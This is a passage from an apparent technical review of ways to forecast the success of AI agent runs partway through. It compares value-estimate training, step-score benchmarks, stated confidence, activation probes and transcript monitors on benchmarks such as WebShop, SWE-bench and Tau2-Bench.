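Suppose λ is 0.95, the model estimates 0.5 after the current step and 0.6 after the next one, and the step after that ends the run in success. The target is then 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.0475 × 0.6 + 0.9025 × 1, or about 0.96. When n steps remain, the outcome has a weight of λⁿ and the model's estimates make up the rest. The outcome's weight is 36 per cent with 20 steps left and 0.6 per cent with 100 left. Early targets in a long run therefore consist almost entirely of the model's own estimates, and information about the outcome reaches them mainly through repeated rounds of training. The experiments did not test this, because WebShop runs ended within six rounds and the grid-world and crafting-game runs within 20.

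AgentPRM also separates a step's "promise", the expected success after an action, from its "progress", the change in that expectation. With Q_t for the training target at step t, the loss is

½(M_t − Q_t)² + β[(M_t − M_(t−1)) − (Q_t − Q_(t−1))]².

Xi and colleagues found that removing the progress term lowered performance on the agent tasks. The term makes training penalise errors in the estimated change in promise between neighbouring steps more heavily. Progress provides no extra information about the outcome, because it is the difference between two estimates of promise and would be exact if they were.

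Using that change to judge an action also assumes that the environment always responds to the same action in the same way. If it doesn't, the change partly reflects luck. In the earlier file search example, the chance of success could fall from 0.6 to 0.3 because the search returned a misleading result, even though searching was a sensible choice.

Temporal-difference labels need less sampling than Monte Carlo labels because no run has to restart from the middle. On WebShop, Monte Carlo labelling used 1.9 times as many sampled tokens. A search guided by the model trained on Monte Carlo labels solved 70.5 per cent of tasks, against 76.0 per cent with temporal-difference labels. The test had only 100 tasks, so chance could explain that gap. The comparison also used only the any-success kind of Monte Carlo label.

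Some training pipelines produce a value estimate as a by-product. For example, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a critic to estimate value alongside the agent. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular alternative that, as Gholipour and colleagues explain, compares each run's reward with the average for other runs of the same task instead of training a critic. This gives one number for the whole run, with no estimate partway through.

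### Progress as a change in value

*Rewarding Progress* (2024), an earlier paper on language-model reasoning, rewards each step by how much it changes the chance of success when a separate "prover" model continues the solution. The choice of prover matters because a very strong one would succeed, and a very weak one would fail, whatever the step, so the change would be close to zero. Search guided by these scores was more than 8 per cent more accurate than search guided by a model that judges only final answers, and 1.5 to 5 times as efficient with computation.

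This design is useful for finding good steps but poorly suited to forecasting. The score measures how much a step changes the prover's chance of success, rather than that of the agent doing the task, and it doesn't reflect how high that chance was before the step. A step that raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.2 scores better than one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8, although the second run is four times as likely to succeed.

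A language model can also write the measure of progress as a program. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o divide robot tasks into subtasks and write a Python function Φ that computes overall progress from the state of the simulation. The reward for moving from state s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

plus a bonus for success, where γ discounts later rewards. On two difficult tasks with a simulated robot arm, training with this reward reached nearly 100 per cent success, while the comparison methods stayed below 15 per cent.

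The paper proves that adding this reward does not change which behaviour is optimal. This is useful in training, but it holds for any function of the state, even one unrelated to the task, so it is not evidence that Φ predicts success. Φ also needs a measure of progress that can be computed from the state, such as the distance between a gripper and a peg, and there is no obvious equivalent for a half-diagnosed software bug.

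### An advantage from two checkpoints

Reinforcement learning often starts from a reference model and limits how far the trained model's word probabilities can move from it. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, use the difference between the two models as a step score, which they call Progress Advantage. If training has reached the best possible trade-off between reward and the penalty for moving away, the trained probability π* of a token a after history s is related to the reference probability π_ref by

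π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp(A(s, a)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty and A is the advantage, meaning how much better this token is than the trained model's typical choice at that point. Taking logarithms gives

A(s, a) = β log[π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)].

A token whose probability rises from 0.10 in the reference model to 0.30 in the trained model scores β × 1.10, and one whose probability falls from 0.20 to 0.05 scores β × −1.39. The calculation needs both models' probabilities for each token in the transcript, but no labels, continuations or extra training. It also accounts for unpredictable responses from the environment, because the advantage already averages over them.

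The formula is exact only if training reached its optimum and the reference is the model that training started from. Developers seldom release intermediate versions, so Oh and colleagues usually had to substitute the public base model. To test how much this substitution matters, they trained a small model themselves on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and sampled 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. The highest-scoring attempt succeeded on every puzzle when they used the true reference. When they substituted the base model, choosing the highest-scoring attempt was only 4.1 percentage points better than choosing at random.

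They repeated the test on FrozenLake, a game in which the intended move happens only 80 per cent of the time. The true reference did about as well as the substitutes, and none came close to always finding a successful attempt. A score for the quality of decisions can't be used to identify runs that failed through bad luck.

Progress Advantage also fails the no-trend test for q_t. The average of log(π*/π_ref) over the trained model's own choices is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which measures how far apart their probabilities are and is never negative. The running total therefore tends to rise in successful and failed runs alike. Averaging over tokens removes the growth with length, but the result is still not a probability.

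Oh and colleagues tested whether the score predicts success. On completed Tau2-Bench runs by four models, its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.87 in the airline domain and between 0.66 and 0.72 in the retail domain. Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging the same retail transcripts, reached an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90 for three of the four models. Each model ran each task only once, so these figures can't show whether the score detects failing runs or only hard tasks. The researchers also chose the best way of combining token scores for each application, which inflates the results somewhat, although they report that a single fixed rule still beat the other methods.

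### Benchmarks for step scores

Two benchmarks from 2026 test step scores directly on agent runs. On *AgentProcessBench*, the best of 20 language models, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the expert label on 81.6 per cent of steps. The share of correct steps and the lengths of the runs suggest that even marking every step correct would score about 63 per cent overall and about 77 per cent on BFCL, where Gemini scored 81.8 per cent. Gemini found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8 per cent of runs. The models also tended to mark too many steps correct and had particular trouble with neutral steps, whose usefulness often becomes clear only later.

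*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 pairs of actions, each with one correct action and one plausible but wrong action after the same history. Guessing which action is correct scores 50 per cent. Three process reward models trained on mathematics scored between 50.8 and 52.8 per cent, and one trained on web navigation scored 49.2. A small model that the researchers had trained on tool-use pairs scored highest, at 78.6 per cent, ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 at 75.1 and GPT-5 at 74.4.

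The labels call for some caution because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which helped verify them, both scored below 50 per cent on the BFCL pairs. The specialised model scored 86.4 per cent on these pairs after training on other BFCL pairs, so part of its lead may come from learning how BFCL pairs were labelled.

Because both actions in a pair follow the same history, task difficulty can't inflate these scores. But the test doesn't require an estimate of how likely either action is to lead to success. A pair with chances of 0.9 and 0.8 counts the same as one with chances of 0.2 and 0.1. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) applies the paired format to whole runs, which brings the comparison closer to the outcome but still requires only a preference.

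### Selecting runs and guiding them

Most evidence for step scores comes from using them to improve an agent. In best-of-N selection, the agent makes N complete attempts and the one with the highest score is selected. For *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read a finished coding run and answer whether it resolved the task, using the relative probability of "yes" as the score. Xi and colleagues used beam search, which applies the score to choose among partial runs as they develop. Zainullina and colleagues combined selection among completed runs with one-step lookahead, in which the critic chooses among several proposed actions before the agent carries one out.

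*When Agents go Astray* introduces SWE-PRM, a process reward model that gives a coding agent feedback during a run about common inefficiencies, such as loops, redundant exploration and failure to stop once the solution is ready.

| Method | Test | Success without the score | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zainullina and colleagues: lookahead and best of 10 | 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Qwen-based agent | 22.8% | 44.1% |
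| Xi and colleagues: beam search, 8 partial runs kept | WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Oh and colleagues: best of 8 | WebShop, Qwen3.5-9B | 26.4% | 42.0% |
| Shum and colleagues: best of 32 | SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 51.6% | 62.0% |
| *When Agents go Astray*: feedback during the run | SWE-bench Verified | 40.0% | 50.6% |

These gains are large, but the agents were much weaker than today's best. The table also leaves out weaker results. On AgentDojo, a set of general tool-use tasks, Progress Advantage picked a successful run from Qwen3.5-9B on 91.8 per cent of tasks, but a single run in which the agent always chose the most probable next word succeeded on 94.8 per cent.

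Small test sets make some other gains uncertain. Fan and colleagues improved best-of-8 selection on GAIA from 56.6 to 64.2 per cent by adding step scores to a judgement of the final result. Their reported percentages all match whole numbers of tasks out of 53, so the improvement is probably four tasks.

SWE-PRM's 10.6-point improvement is a net gain of 53 tasks out of 500, at an added cost of as little as $0.20. The advice helped overall, but this result doesn't show how accurately the model identified failing runs, because the advice changes the outcome. If the model correctly identifies a failing run and its feedback helps the agent recover, the run succeeds and the model appears to have been wrong. Feedback can also cause failures in runs that would have succeeded, and the net gain doesn't show how many. Measuring the model's accuracy would require recording its judgements without showing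 them to the agent.

### Why a good selector can be a poor forecaster

Best-of-N selection depends only on which run has the highest score within each task. Suppose that on a hard task a successful run scores 0.30 and a failed one 0.25, while on an easy task a successful run scores 0.95 and a failed one 0.90. Best-of-N picks the successful run on both tasks, but a rule that stops runs scoring below 0.5 would stop the successful run on the hard task and let the failed run on the easy task continue.

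Shum and colleagues found that two early versions of their scorer improved best-of-N selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, even though their AUROCs differed by 0.095. One version also had a third of the other's expected calibration error, which is the average gap between scores and success rates after grouping runs with similar scores.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. The next table compares three scorers on the same runs, 32 by Qwen3-Coder-Flash for each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

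| Scorer | AUROC | Calibration error | Success with best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% |
| DeepSWE | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% |

The agent succeeded on 51.6 per cent of single attempts, so the SWE-Gym scorer was no help in choosing between runs of the same task, even though its AUROC was nearly the same as SWE-RM's. Its AUROC may have come mostly from telling easy tasks from hard ones, which would explain this result.

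All these figures describe finished runs. A model that judges completed patches well may predict poorly at step 10, when there is no patch to judge. One-step lookahead is better evidence about unfinished runs because the critic has to compare actions mid-task. But it too only requires the critic to correctly rank actions that share a history, so a critic whose estimates were all 0.3 too high would choose the same actions.

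The level of a value estimate also depends on which agent produced its training data. Qiao and colleagues write the error for a new agent B, when agent A supplied the training continuations, as

r − q_B = (r − q_A) + (q_A − q_B).

More data and better training can shrink r − q_A, but they do not change q_A − q_B. To measure this second gap, researchers in one study trained a process reward model on visual mathematics problems, then had a weak two-billion-parameter model complete each partial solution 16 times. The reward model's predictions were too high on average, and more so on an unfamiliar set of problems. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) also found that process reward models consistently overestimated success, especially for weaker models and harder mathematics problems.

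Neither experiment used agents, but the same gap should arise between agents that differ in ability. Even a perfect value estimate for the larger of the two models Shen and colleagues compared would be far too optimistic when applied to the smaller.

Qiao and colleagues correct the problem by training several reward models and giving more weight to those with lower predictions. This suits a weak agent scored by models trained on a stronger agent's data. Evaluators often have the opposite problem, because a newly released agent may be stronger than the agents that produced the training data. Lowering the predictions would then make them less accurate.

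Training on runs from several agents is a more neutral remedy, but its results are mixed. For Qwen3-Coder-Flash, Shum and colleagues got a calibration error of 0.148 after training on the agent's own runs, 0.113 after training on runs by Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.033 after training on a mixture. For the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max, training on the agent's own runs gave the lowest error, 0.067 compared with 0.082 for the mixture. An evaluator who wants to use the scores as probabilities would have to check them against complete runs of each new agent.

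Searching for high scores also finds runs that the scorer has overrated. Suppose a scorer wrongly gives its top score to 1 per cent of failed runs. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 4 per cent among four failed runs and about 28 per cent among 32. Shum and colleagues observed this effect when some scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples selected worse runs as the number of candidates grew. In Xi and colleagues' WebShop experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter agent, widening the beam search from two partial runs to eight reduced success from 19.5 to 8.0 per cent when a model trained only on final outcomes scored the runs. With AgentPRM as the scorer, the same change raised success from 30.5 to 62.5 per cent.

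Errors in a score matter even more when an agent is trained to maximise it. When Shum and colleagues used their two early scorers as rewards, the agent improved steadily with the better calibrated one, but training with the other became unstable and collapsed. In a later comparison on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, an agent trained only on SWE-RM's scores solved 31.3 per cent of tasks, while one trained on a poorly calibrated scorer with similar selection performance solved 15.0 per cent.

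## Confidence, activations and trained monitors

Developers can also forecast a run's outcome from the agent's stated confidence, its token probabilities, its internal activations or a monitor that reads the transcript. These signals tend to become more accurate as a run proceeds, but their published AUROCs after a single step vary widely, from about 0.5 to 0.86.

### Asking the agent

*Last Step Matters* tracked stated confidence through long web-research runs. Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, answered questions from three benchmarks: 200 from BrowseComp, whose answers are obscure facts that take persistent searching to find; 289 from its Chinese counterpart; and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and gave a confidence between 0 and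 100 with each call. The table shows how well stated confidence predicted the outcome at different points in the run, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Success rate | AUROC at 20% of the run | At 50% | At 70% | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 39.4% | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| GLM-4.7 | 38.4% | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
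| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.7% | 0.564 | 0.561 | 0.567 | 0.876 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.647 | 0.820 |

Confidence predicted success well once the run had finished, with an average AUROC of 0.85. The average was only 0.60 halfway through the run and still below 0.70 at 90 per cent. Among runs with confidence below 80 at the halfway point, 68 per cent failed, compared with about 62 per cent of all runs. Among runs below that threshold at the end, 95 per cent had failed, but these failures were fewer than half of the total.

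Confidence at the halfway point would probably predict success less well in use than it did in this test, because the AUROCs pool runs of different questions and the halfway point depends on a run's final length.

The wording of the prompt could have had the opposite effect, because it asked how likely the current step was to return relevant information, and an agent can be rightly sure of that in a run that will fail. The researchers also tried two prompts that asked for the chance of a correct final answer, one within the run and one in a separate call. Confidence was again a weak predictor of success until near the end, although they checked this with only one model on two benchmarks. The original wording also makes it hard to tell whether the agents were overconfident. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77 per cent and only 31 per cent of the runs would succeed, but the first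 figure is about the current step and the second is about the final answer.

Token probabilities are available without asking the agent anything. Perplexity, one measure based on them, is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave its own words, so two words with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 have a perplexity of 4. None of the four token measures in the study exceeded 0.60 halfway through the episode. A classifier trained on these measures and the agent's stated confidence did no better than stated confidence alone.

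The direction of these measures also depended on the model. Averaged over complete runs, high perplexity was associated with failure for Qwen3.5-27B (AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.67) but with success for DeepSeek-V3.2 (between 0.27 and 0.39). A warning rule based on perplexity would therefore have to be fitted to each model separately.

Even the 0.85 at the end probably reflects question difficulty in part. For two of the models, the researchers counted the different answers that appeared among a question's eight runs. This gives one number per question, so it can't separate right from wrong attempts on the same question, yet its AUROC on BrowseComp was 0.84. Final confidence scored a little over 0.90. Confidence did provide some information beyond difficulty. When the researchers grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by success rate, confidence once the agent had settled on its last line of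 search still had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.82 within each group.

Confidence was more useful midway through command-line work. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, it predicted success with AUROCs of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.78 for three of the models at the halfway point. The researchers suggest that this is because shell commands leave lasting changes, while an agent can abandon a web search without lasting effects. Early steps in a coding task would then affect its outcome more. But the AUROCs were already between 0.66 and 0.76 at 20 per cent of the run, which would also happen if the agents recognised hard tasks from the start. Comparing attempts at the same task would distinguish between the two explanations.

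### Probing the activations

As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, called its activations. A linear probe is a very simple classifier applied to that list:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each number in it, b is a constant, and p is the estimated chance of failure. The researcher fits w and b on past runs with known outcomes. Since the probe can only add up weighted numbers, if it predicts failure well, the activations already contained information about the outcome in a simple form, whether or not the agent would have stated it.

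In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on three small models, with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, in two simulated environments. These were WebShop and TextCraft, a game in which the agent crafts items by following multi-stage recipes. Each model attempted 100 TextCraft tasks eight times each and 200 WebShop tasks four times each, for 800 runs per environment. The researchers trained a separate probe for each round, meaning one action and the environment's response, using the activations at the action's last token.

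On TextCraft, the probes for Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 in the first round. On WebShop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 by the third, while the one for Llama-3.2-3B stayed near chance through the second. A comparison model used only easily computed, observable features, such as the amount of text generated, the average token probability and the number of earlier error messages. It was barely better than chance in the first round and took two or three more rounds to reach its peak.

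Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found almost no early signal with the same kind of probe. They replayed coding runs by two larger models, each with ten attempts at the same 500 SWE-bench tasks, and read the activations from four layers after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10. The within-task AUROC averaged 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. Only one combination of layer and turn, with an AUROC of 0.551, was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

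The data for Laguna-XS.2 rule out a strong effect. With 142 tasks that had both outcomes, the standard error was 0.0193. A test detects an effect four times in five if the effect is about 2.8 standard errors from chance, which here is 0.5 + 2.8 × 0.0193, or 0.554. The researchers treat values above this as ruled out, and an interval of two standard errors around the estimate of 0.513 has about the same upper limit. A true value of 0.53 is still possible. The limit applies only to linear probes and to runs of up to 16,000 tokens, since the researchers left out longer runs to save memory.

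The probes could detect a signal when one was present. The same procedure reached an AUROC of 1.0 when given a feature that encoded the outcome, and probes identified the code repository from the activations almost perfectly. The activations also encoded how long the run had become, but length didn't help predict success among runs of the same task. A baseline using only the number of tokens and turns so far beat the best probe on pooled AUROC at every checkpoint, but its within-task AUROC was about 0.50.

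The most important difference between the two studies is what their AUROCs compare. Ruan and colleagues pooled runs of different tasks. With eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, at most 1 per cent of the pairs of successful and failed runs behind their first-round TextCraft figures come from the same task. Those figures would therefore hardly change if the probe could only guess which attempts at a given task would succeed. Each task was scored by probes that had not been trained on its runs, which prevents a probe from memorising the task, but a probe can still learn general signs of difficulty, such as a long recipe.

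Task difficulty could also explain why the activations predicted outcomes so much better than observable behaviour did in the first round. The activations contain information about the task prompt. The behavioural model received almost none apart from the prompt's length, so it had little basis for predicting failure until the agent made mistakes.

Pooling can explain only part of the difference. For Laguna-XS.2, the pooled AUROC was about 0.62, only about 0.11 above the within-task figure and well below 0.86. The environments and models must matter too. More than a third of the runs in Ruan and colleagues' data finished within two rounds, so the first round was often at least half the run, while one turn is a small part of a coding run. The WebShop results also suggest that the signal contains some information about the run itself, since the AUROC rose by 0.3 in two rounds while each task's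 difficulty stayed fixed. However, the AUROC could also have risen because the shop's search results revealed more about how hard the task was.

Ruan and colleagues' runs could settle much of this because they already include repeated attempts at the same tasks. This would require calculating the within-task AUROC at each round and training another probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the agent has acted. If that probe did as well as the first-round probe, the early signal would mostly reflect task difficulty. Testing a small model on coding tasks and a larger one on TextCraft would then show whether the model or the environment accounts for the rest.

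### Monitors that read the transcript

A transcript monitor doesn't need access to the model's activations, so it also works with closed models. The monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* reduces each message to a type of activity, such as a search, an edit or a test, and treats the last activity as the current state. It estimates the probability of each next activity by counting how often that activity followed the same state in past runs. Describing each of twelve datasets took only 7 to 43 states.

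To predict failure, one can build one such table from successful runs and another from failed runs, then average the following score over the steps of a new run:

log₂ [P_fail(next activity | state) / P_success(next activity | state)].

Suppose agents follow an edit with another edit 50 per cent of the time in failed runs and 20 per cent of the time in successful ones. Each such pair of edits then shifts the score towards failure by log₂(0.5/0.2), or 1.32, before averaging. The score depends only on the kinds of actions and their order, so a correct edit and a wrong edit count the same if the agent does the same things afterwards.

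Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt this monitor and found a within-task AUROC of 0.507 and a pooled AUROC of 0.565 after one turn. They also trained their own predictors on a wider set of features, including the words in the transcript, error messages and repeated actions. The table shows results for the SWE-agent collection, where the signal was strongest.

| Turns seen | Runs still going | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
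|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

On the SWE-rebench collection, the within-task AUROC stayed close to chance, between 0.494 and 0.501 from turn 2 to turn 20 over 67,074 runs, while the pooled AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.67. On LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC ranged from 0.498 to 0.542. The choice of features doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two coding collections, because using the SWE-rebench features on the SWE-agent runs changed the results by at most 0.035. Training a predictor specifically to rank attempts at the same task helped only slightly, giving an AUROC of 0.547 after five turns.

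The researchers then ran the released version of EarlyEval on SWE-rebench. Before the agent had done anything, its pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72, entirely because of differences between tasks. Its within-task AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 after five steps, and still below 0.58 at the end of the run. On SWE-agent runs, within-task AUROC after five steps was slightly higher, at 0.50 to 0.57.

These results are compatible with the 89 to 97 per cent accuracy that Shi and colleagues report for EarlyEval. Their monitor trains on other agents' runs of the same benchmark, so it can learn which tasks agents usually solve, and it predicts only when it is confident. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35 per cent of runs and predicted about 95 per cent of those correctly.

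### Detecting an error that has already happened

Some of the better results for transcript monitors come from the easier problem of detecting a serious error that has already happened. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, compared several signals on 2,183 website runs by five models. For each failed run, a language model identified the first serious error that the agent never corrected. Prefixes that ended before that error counted as on track, and longer ones counted as failing. On 150 runs checked by people, the model's choice was within one step of theirs 80 per cent of the time.

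The table gives AUROCs for Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites. The second column uses a classifier trained on token probabilities, which were unavailable for Claude. The third uses 31 simple features of the transcript, such as repeated actions, loops and failed clicks.

| Model | Stated confidence | Token probabilities | Transcript features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.693 | not available | 0.772 |
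| GPT-5.2 | 0.568 | 0.738 | 0.742 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.662 | 0.736 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.588 | 0.845 | 0.840 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 0.649 | 0.733 | 0.724 |

Simple features of the transcript did about as well as the classifier with access to token probabilities, and better than stated confidence for every model, which is useful for anyone monitoring a closed model. But these AUROCs measure how well a signal detects an error that has already occurred. A prefix from a run that will go wrong ten steps later counts as on track, whereas the continuation-success probability would already reflect the risk of that error. The pooled prefixes also come from different points in their runs, and late ones are more likely to follow an error. A signal could therefore score higher partly by tracking how far the run has gone, although the researchers reduced this problem by turning counts into rates. Each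 model had roughly one run per task, so the data can't show within-task accuracy.

A small experiment in *Last Step Matters* found the same advantage for reading the transcript midway through a run. The researchers had GLM-5.1 read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and look for repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the count of failed searches had an AUROC of 0.680, against 0.560 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, confidence was a much better predictor, with 0.933 against 0.806. The halfway score probably overstates how well the count predicts success, because longer runs have had more time to accumulate failed searches by their halfway point.

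Early prediction may be hard partly because failed runs contain little early evidence of failure. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, had three language models rate how relevant each turn of a failed run was to the failure. On AppWorld, where agents complete everyday tasks through simulated apps, 11 per cent of turns received a high rating, and the first came 63 per cent of the way through on average. In the ALFWorld household simulation, the figures were 10 and 69 per cent. In three sets of conversations, 5 to 9 per cent of turns received a high rating, and the first came 59 to 84 per cent of the way through. Since the ratings were made with knowledge of the failure, a highly rated turn may not have looked alarming at the time.

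Baidya and colleagues designed a monitor for this kind of evidence. During training, it gives each turn k a risk score s_k and a weight π_k, with the weights adding up to one, and predicts the outcome from

r = Σ π_k s_k.

If three turns have risk scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the prediction is 0.77, of which 0.72 comes from the last turn. The only training label is the outcome of the run, so the model has to learn which turns matter. In a live run, a second network estimates the weights from the prefix, and the monitor combines the most important turns so far with an ordinary prediction from the whole prefix. This raised the best accuracy from 74.8 to 76.8 per cent on AppWorld and from 92.5 to 94.6 per cent on ALFWorld. The gains are small, and the confidence intervals overlap in both cases.

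### The strength of the agent

Stronger agents may be harder to monitor. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.66 between a model's capability and the within-task AUROC of their predictor. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. After ten turns of the SWE-agent runs, the AUROC was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one. The signal was absent in the SWE-rebench runs, which came from a model with 480 billion parameters.

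The figures for individual LiveClawBench models are rough. Each model had about 29 usable tasks, most with only three attempts, which implies a standard error of around 0.08. Neither of the two strongest models differs detectably from chance, so the evidence is the trend across all 17 models. The tasks also differ between models, because the ones that a stronger model sometimes solves and sometimes fails are harder. The researchers describe the result as an association and don't claim that capability causes it.

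One possible cause is that strong and weak agents fail in different ways. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared failed coding runs with the reference fixes. In SWE-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, the small model Qwen3-8B opened fewer than half of the relevant files in 41 per cent of its failures, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5. In 68 per cent of its failures, GPT-5 edited at least half of the right functions but still produced a wrong patch. An agent that can't find the right file will probably leave visible signs, such as a long series of searches. A wrong edit in the right place looks much like a correct one, especially if the monitor records only the type of action.

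The pattern isn't universal. In the confidence results from *Last Step Matters*, Kimi K2.6 had both the highest success rate and the highest AUROC at the halfway point. The other four models showed no clear relation between the two. An agent's confidence may predict success better as the agent becomes more capable, even as its transcripts become harder to interpret, but five models are too few to establish that.

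### Learning from other attempts at the same task

The strongest evidence against the pessimistic results comes from Precog-RM, the predictor that Gill and colleagues used to stop training runs early. It compares a run with completed attempts at the same task. A standard text encoder turns every action and observation into a list of 3,072 numbers, and a small neural network condenses the whole run into a single point in a space with 128 dimensions. The average position of the known successes gives one reference point and the average position of the known failures gives another. If a new run is at distance d_s from the first and d_f from the second, its estimated chance of success is

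e^(−d_s) / (e^(−d_s) + e^(−d_f)).

At distances of 1 and 2, for example, this is 0.73.

The researchers trained the network by repeatedly picking a task, taking four successes and four failures as the examples, and having it classify other attempts at that task. They tested it on tasks left out of training, using 50 runs per task by each of three models. All the AUROCs are within-task.

On complete runs, with about 33 labelled attempts per task, Precog-RM's AUROC was 0.925 to 0.950 on Tau2-Bench, 0.873 to 0.923 on BFCL, and 0.777 to 0.865 on AgentClinic, where the agent questions a simulated patient and makes a diagnosis. Simpler classifiers fitted to each task came close. Precog-RM's main advantage was that it needed fewer examples. With two successes and two failures, it matched the best of those classifiers with eight of each.

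Gill and colleagues also trained a version for unfinished runs. It stops a run when the estimated chance of success rises above 90 per cent or falls below 10 per cent. On Tau2-Bench it stopped 45 per cent of runs, correctly predicted the outcome of 84 per cent of those, and saved 20 per cent of all steps. On BFCL it stopped 37 per cent of runs, predicted 90 per cent of those correctly, and saved 16 per cent of steps. On AgentClinic its predictions were near chance at every threshold, although it stopped fewer runs there.

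These are the best results for unfinished runs of the same task, but an 84 per cent accuracy is hard to compare with an AUROC. Each test task had at least five successes and five failures in 50 runs, so an agent's pass rate could range from 10 to 90 per cent. On the most uneven tasks, always guessing the more common outcome would be 90 per cent accurate. The probabilities were also somewhat overconfident on Tau2-Bench, since predictions made with at least 90 per cent confidence should be right at least 90 per cent of the time.

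Stopping 45 per cent of runs saved 20 per cent of the steps, so stopping a run saved, on average, about 44 per cent of the steps in an average run. If the stopped runs would otherwise have been of typical length, they were stopped a little after the halfway point, much later than the first few turns, when the probes and monitors failed.

### Why the results differ

Seeing more of the run helps, but doesn't explain the whole difference. The next table compares within-task AUROCs on complete runs only.

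| Predictor | Runs | Labelled attempts at the same task | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyEval | SWE-rebench (coding) | none | below 0.58 |
| Transcript predictor | LiveClawBench (ten domains) | none | 0.587 |
| Behavioural features | Latent Programming Horizons (coding) | none | 0.656 |
| Precog-RM | AgentClinic (diagnosis) | about 33 | 0.777–0.865 |
| Precog-RM | BFCL (tool calls) | about 33 | 0.873–0.923 |
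| Precog-RM | Tau2-Bench (customer service) | about 33 | 0.925–0.950 |

The labelled attempts probably explain much of the gap. In a smaller experiment on Tau2-Bench, Gill and colleagues gave an untrained network, with random weights, four successes and four failures from each task. It reached an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.906 for the trained version. Most of the signal therefore came from comparing a run's actions and observations with those of earlier successes and failures. On benchmarks absent from its training, the trained network did worse than the untrained one (0.687 against 0.740), so what it had learned about success on one benchmark didn't carry over to the others.

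The type of task is the other likely explanation. A Tau2-Bench run succeeds if the agent leaves the database in the right state and tells the customer the right things. Both appear in the transcript, so a predictor with a few examples can learn that successful runs cancel one particular order and failed runs don't. When the run is complete, this is closer to grading it than to forecasting its outcome. The success of a software patch can depend on a single condition in a line of code, which is much harder to detect from a general description of the text.

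AgentClinic shows that labelled attempts aren't always enough. An agent can often reach the diagnosis from its own medical knowledge, whatever it asks the patient. When the researchers removed the ability to order tests, 62 to 83 per cent of the scenarios, depending on the model, showed no clear drop in success. They excluded those scenarios from the evaluation, along with the last step of every run, which states the diagnosis. AgentClinic's AUROC was still the lowest of the three benchmarks.

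Model strength explains less here. Gill and colleagues ranked their models by published Tau2-Bench scores, and the strongest, DeepSeek-V3.2, was the easiest to predict on Tau2-Bench. On BFCL, it was harder to predict than Qwen3-Next-80B and about as hard as GPT-5-mini. If a stronger agent's failures are in fact harder for a general monitor to detect, examples from the same agent and task may make up for this by showing what that agent's failures look like.

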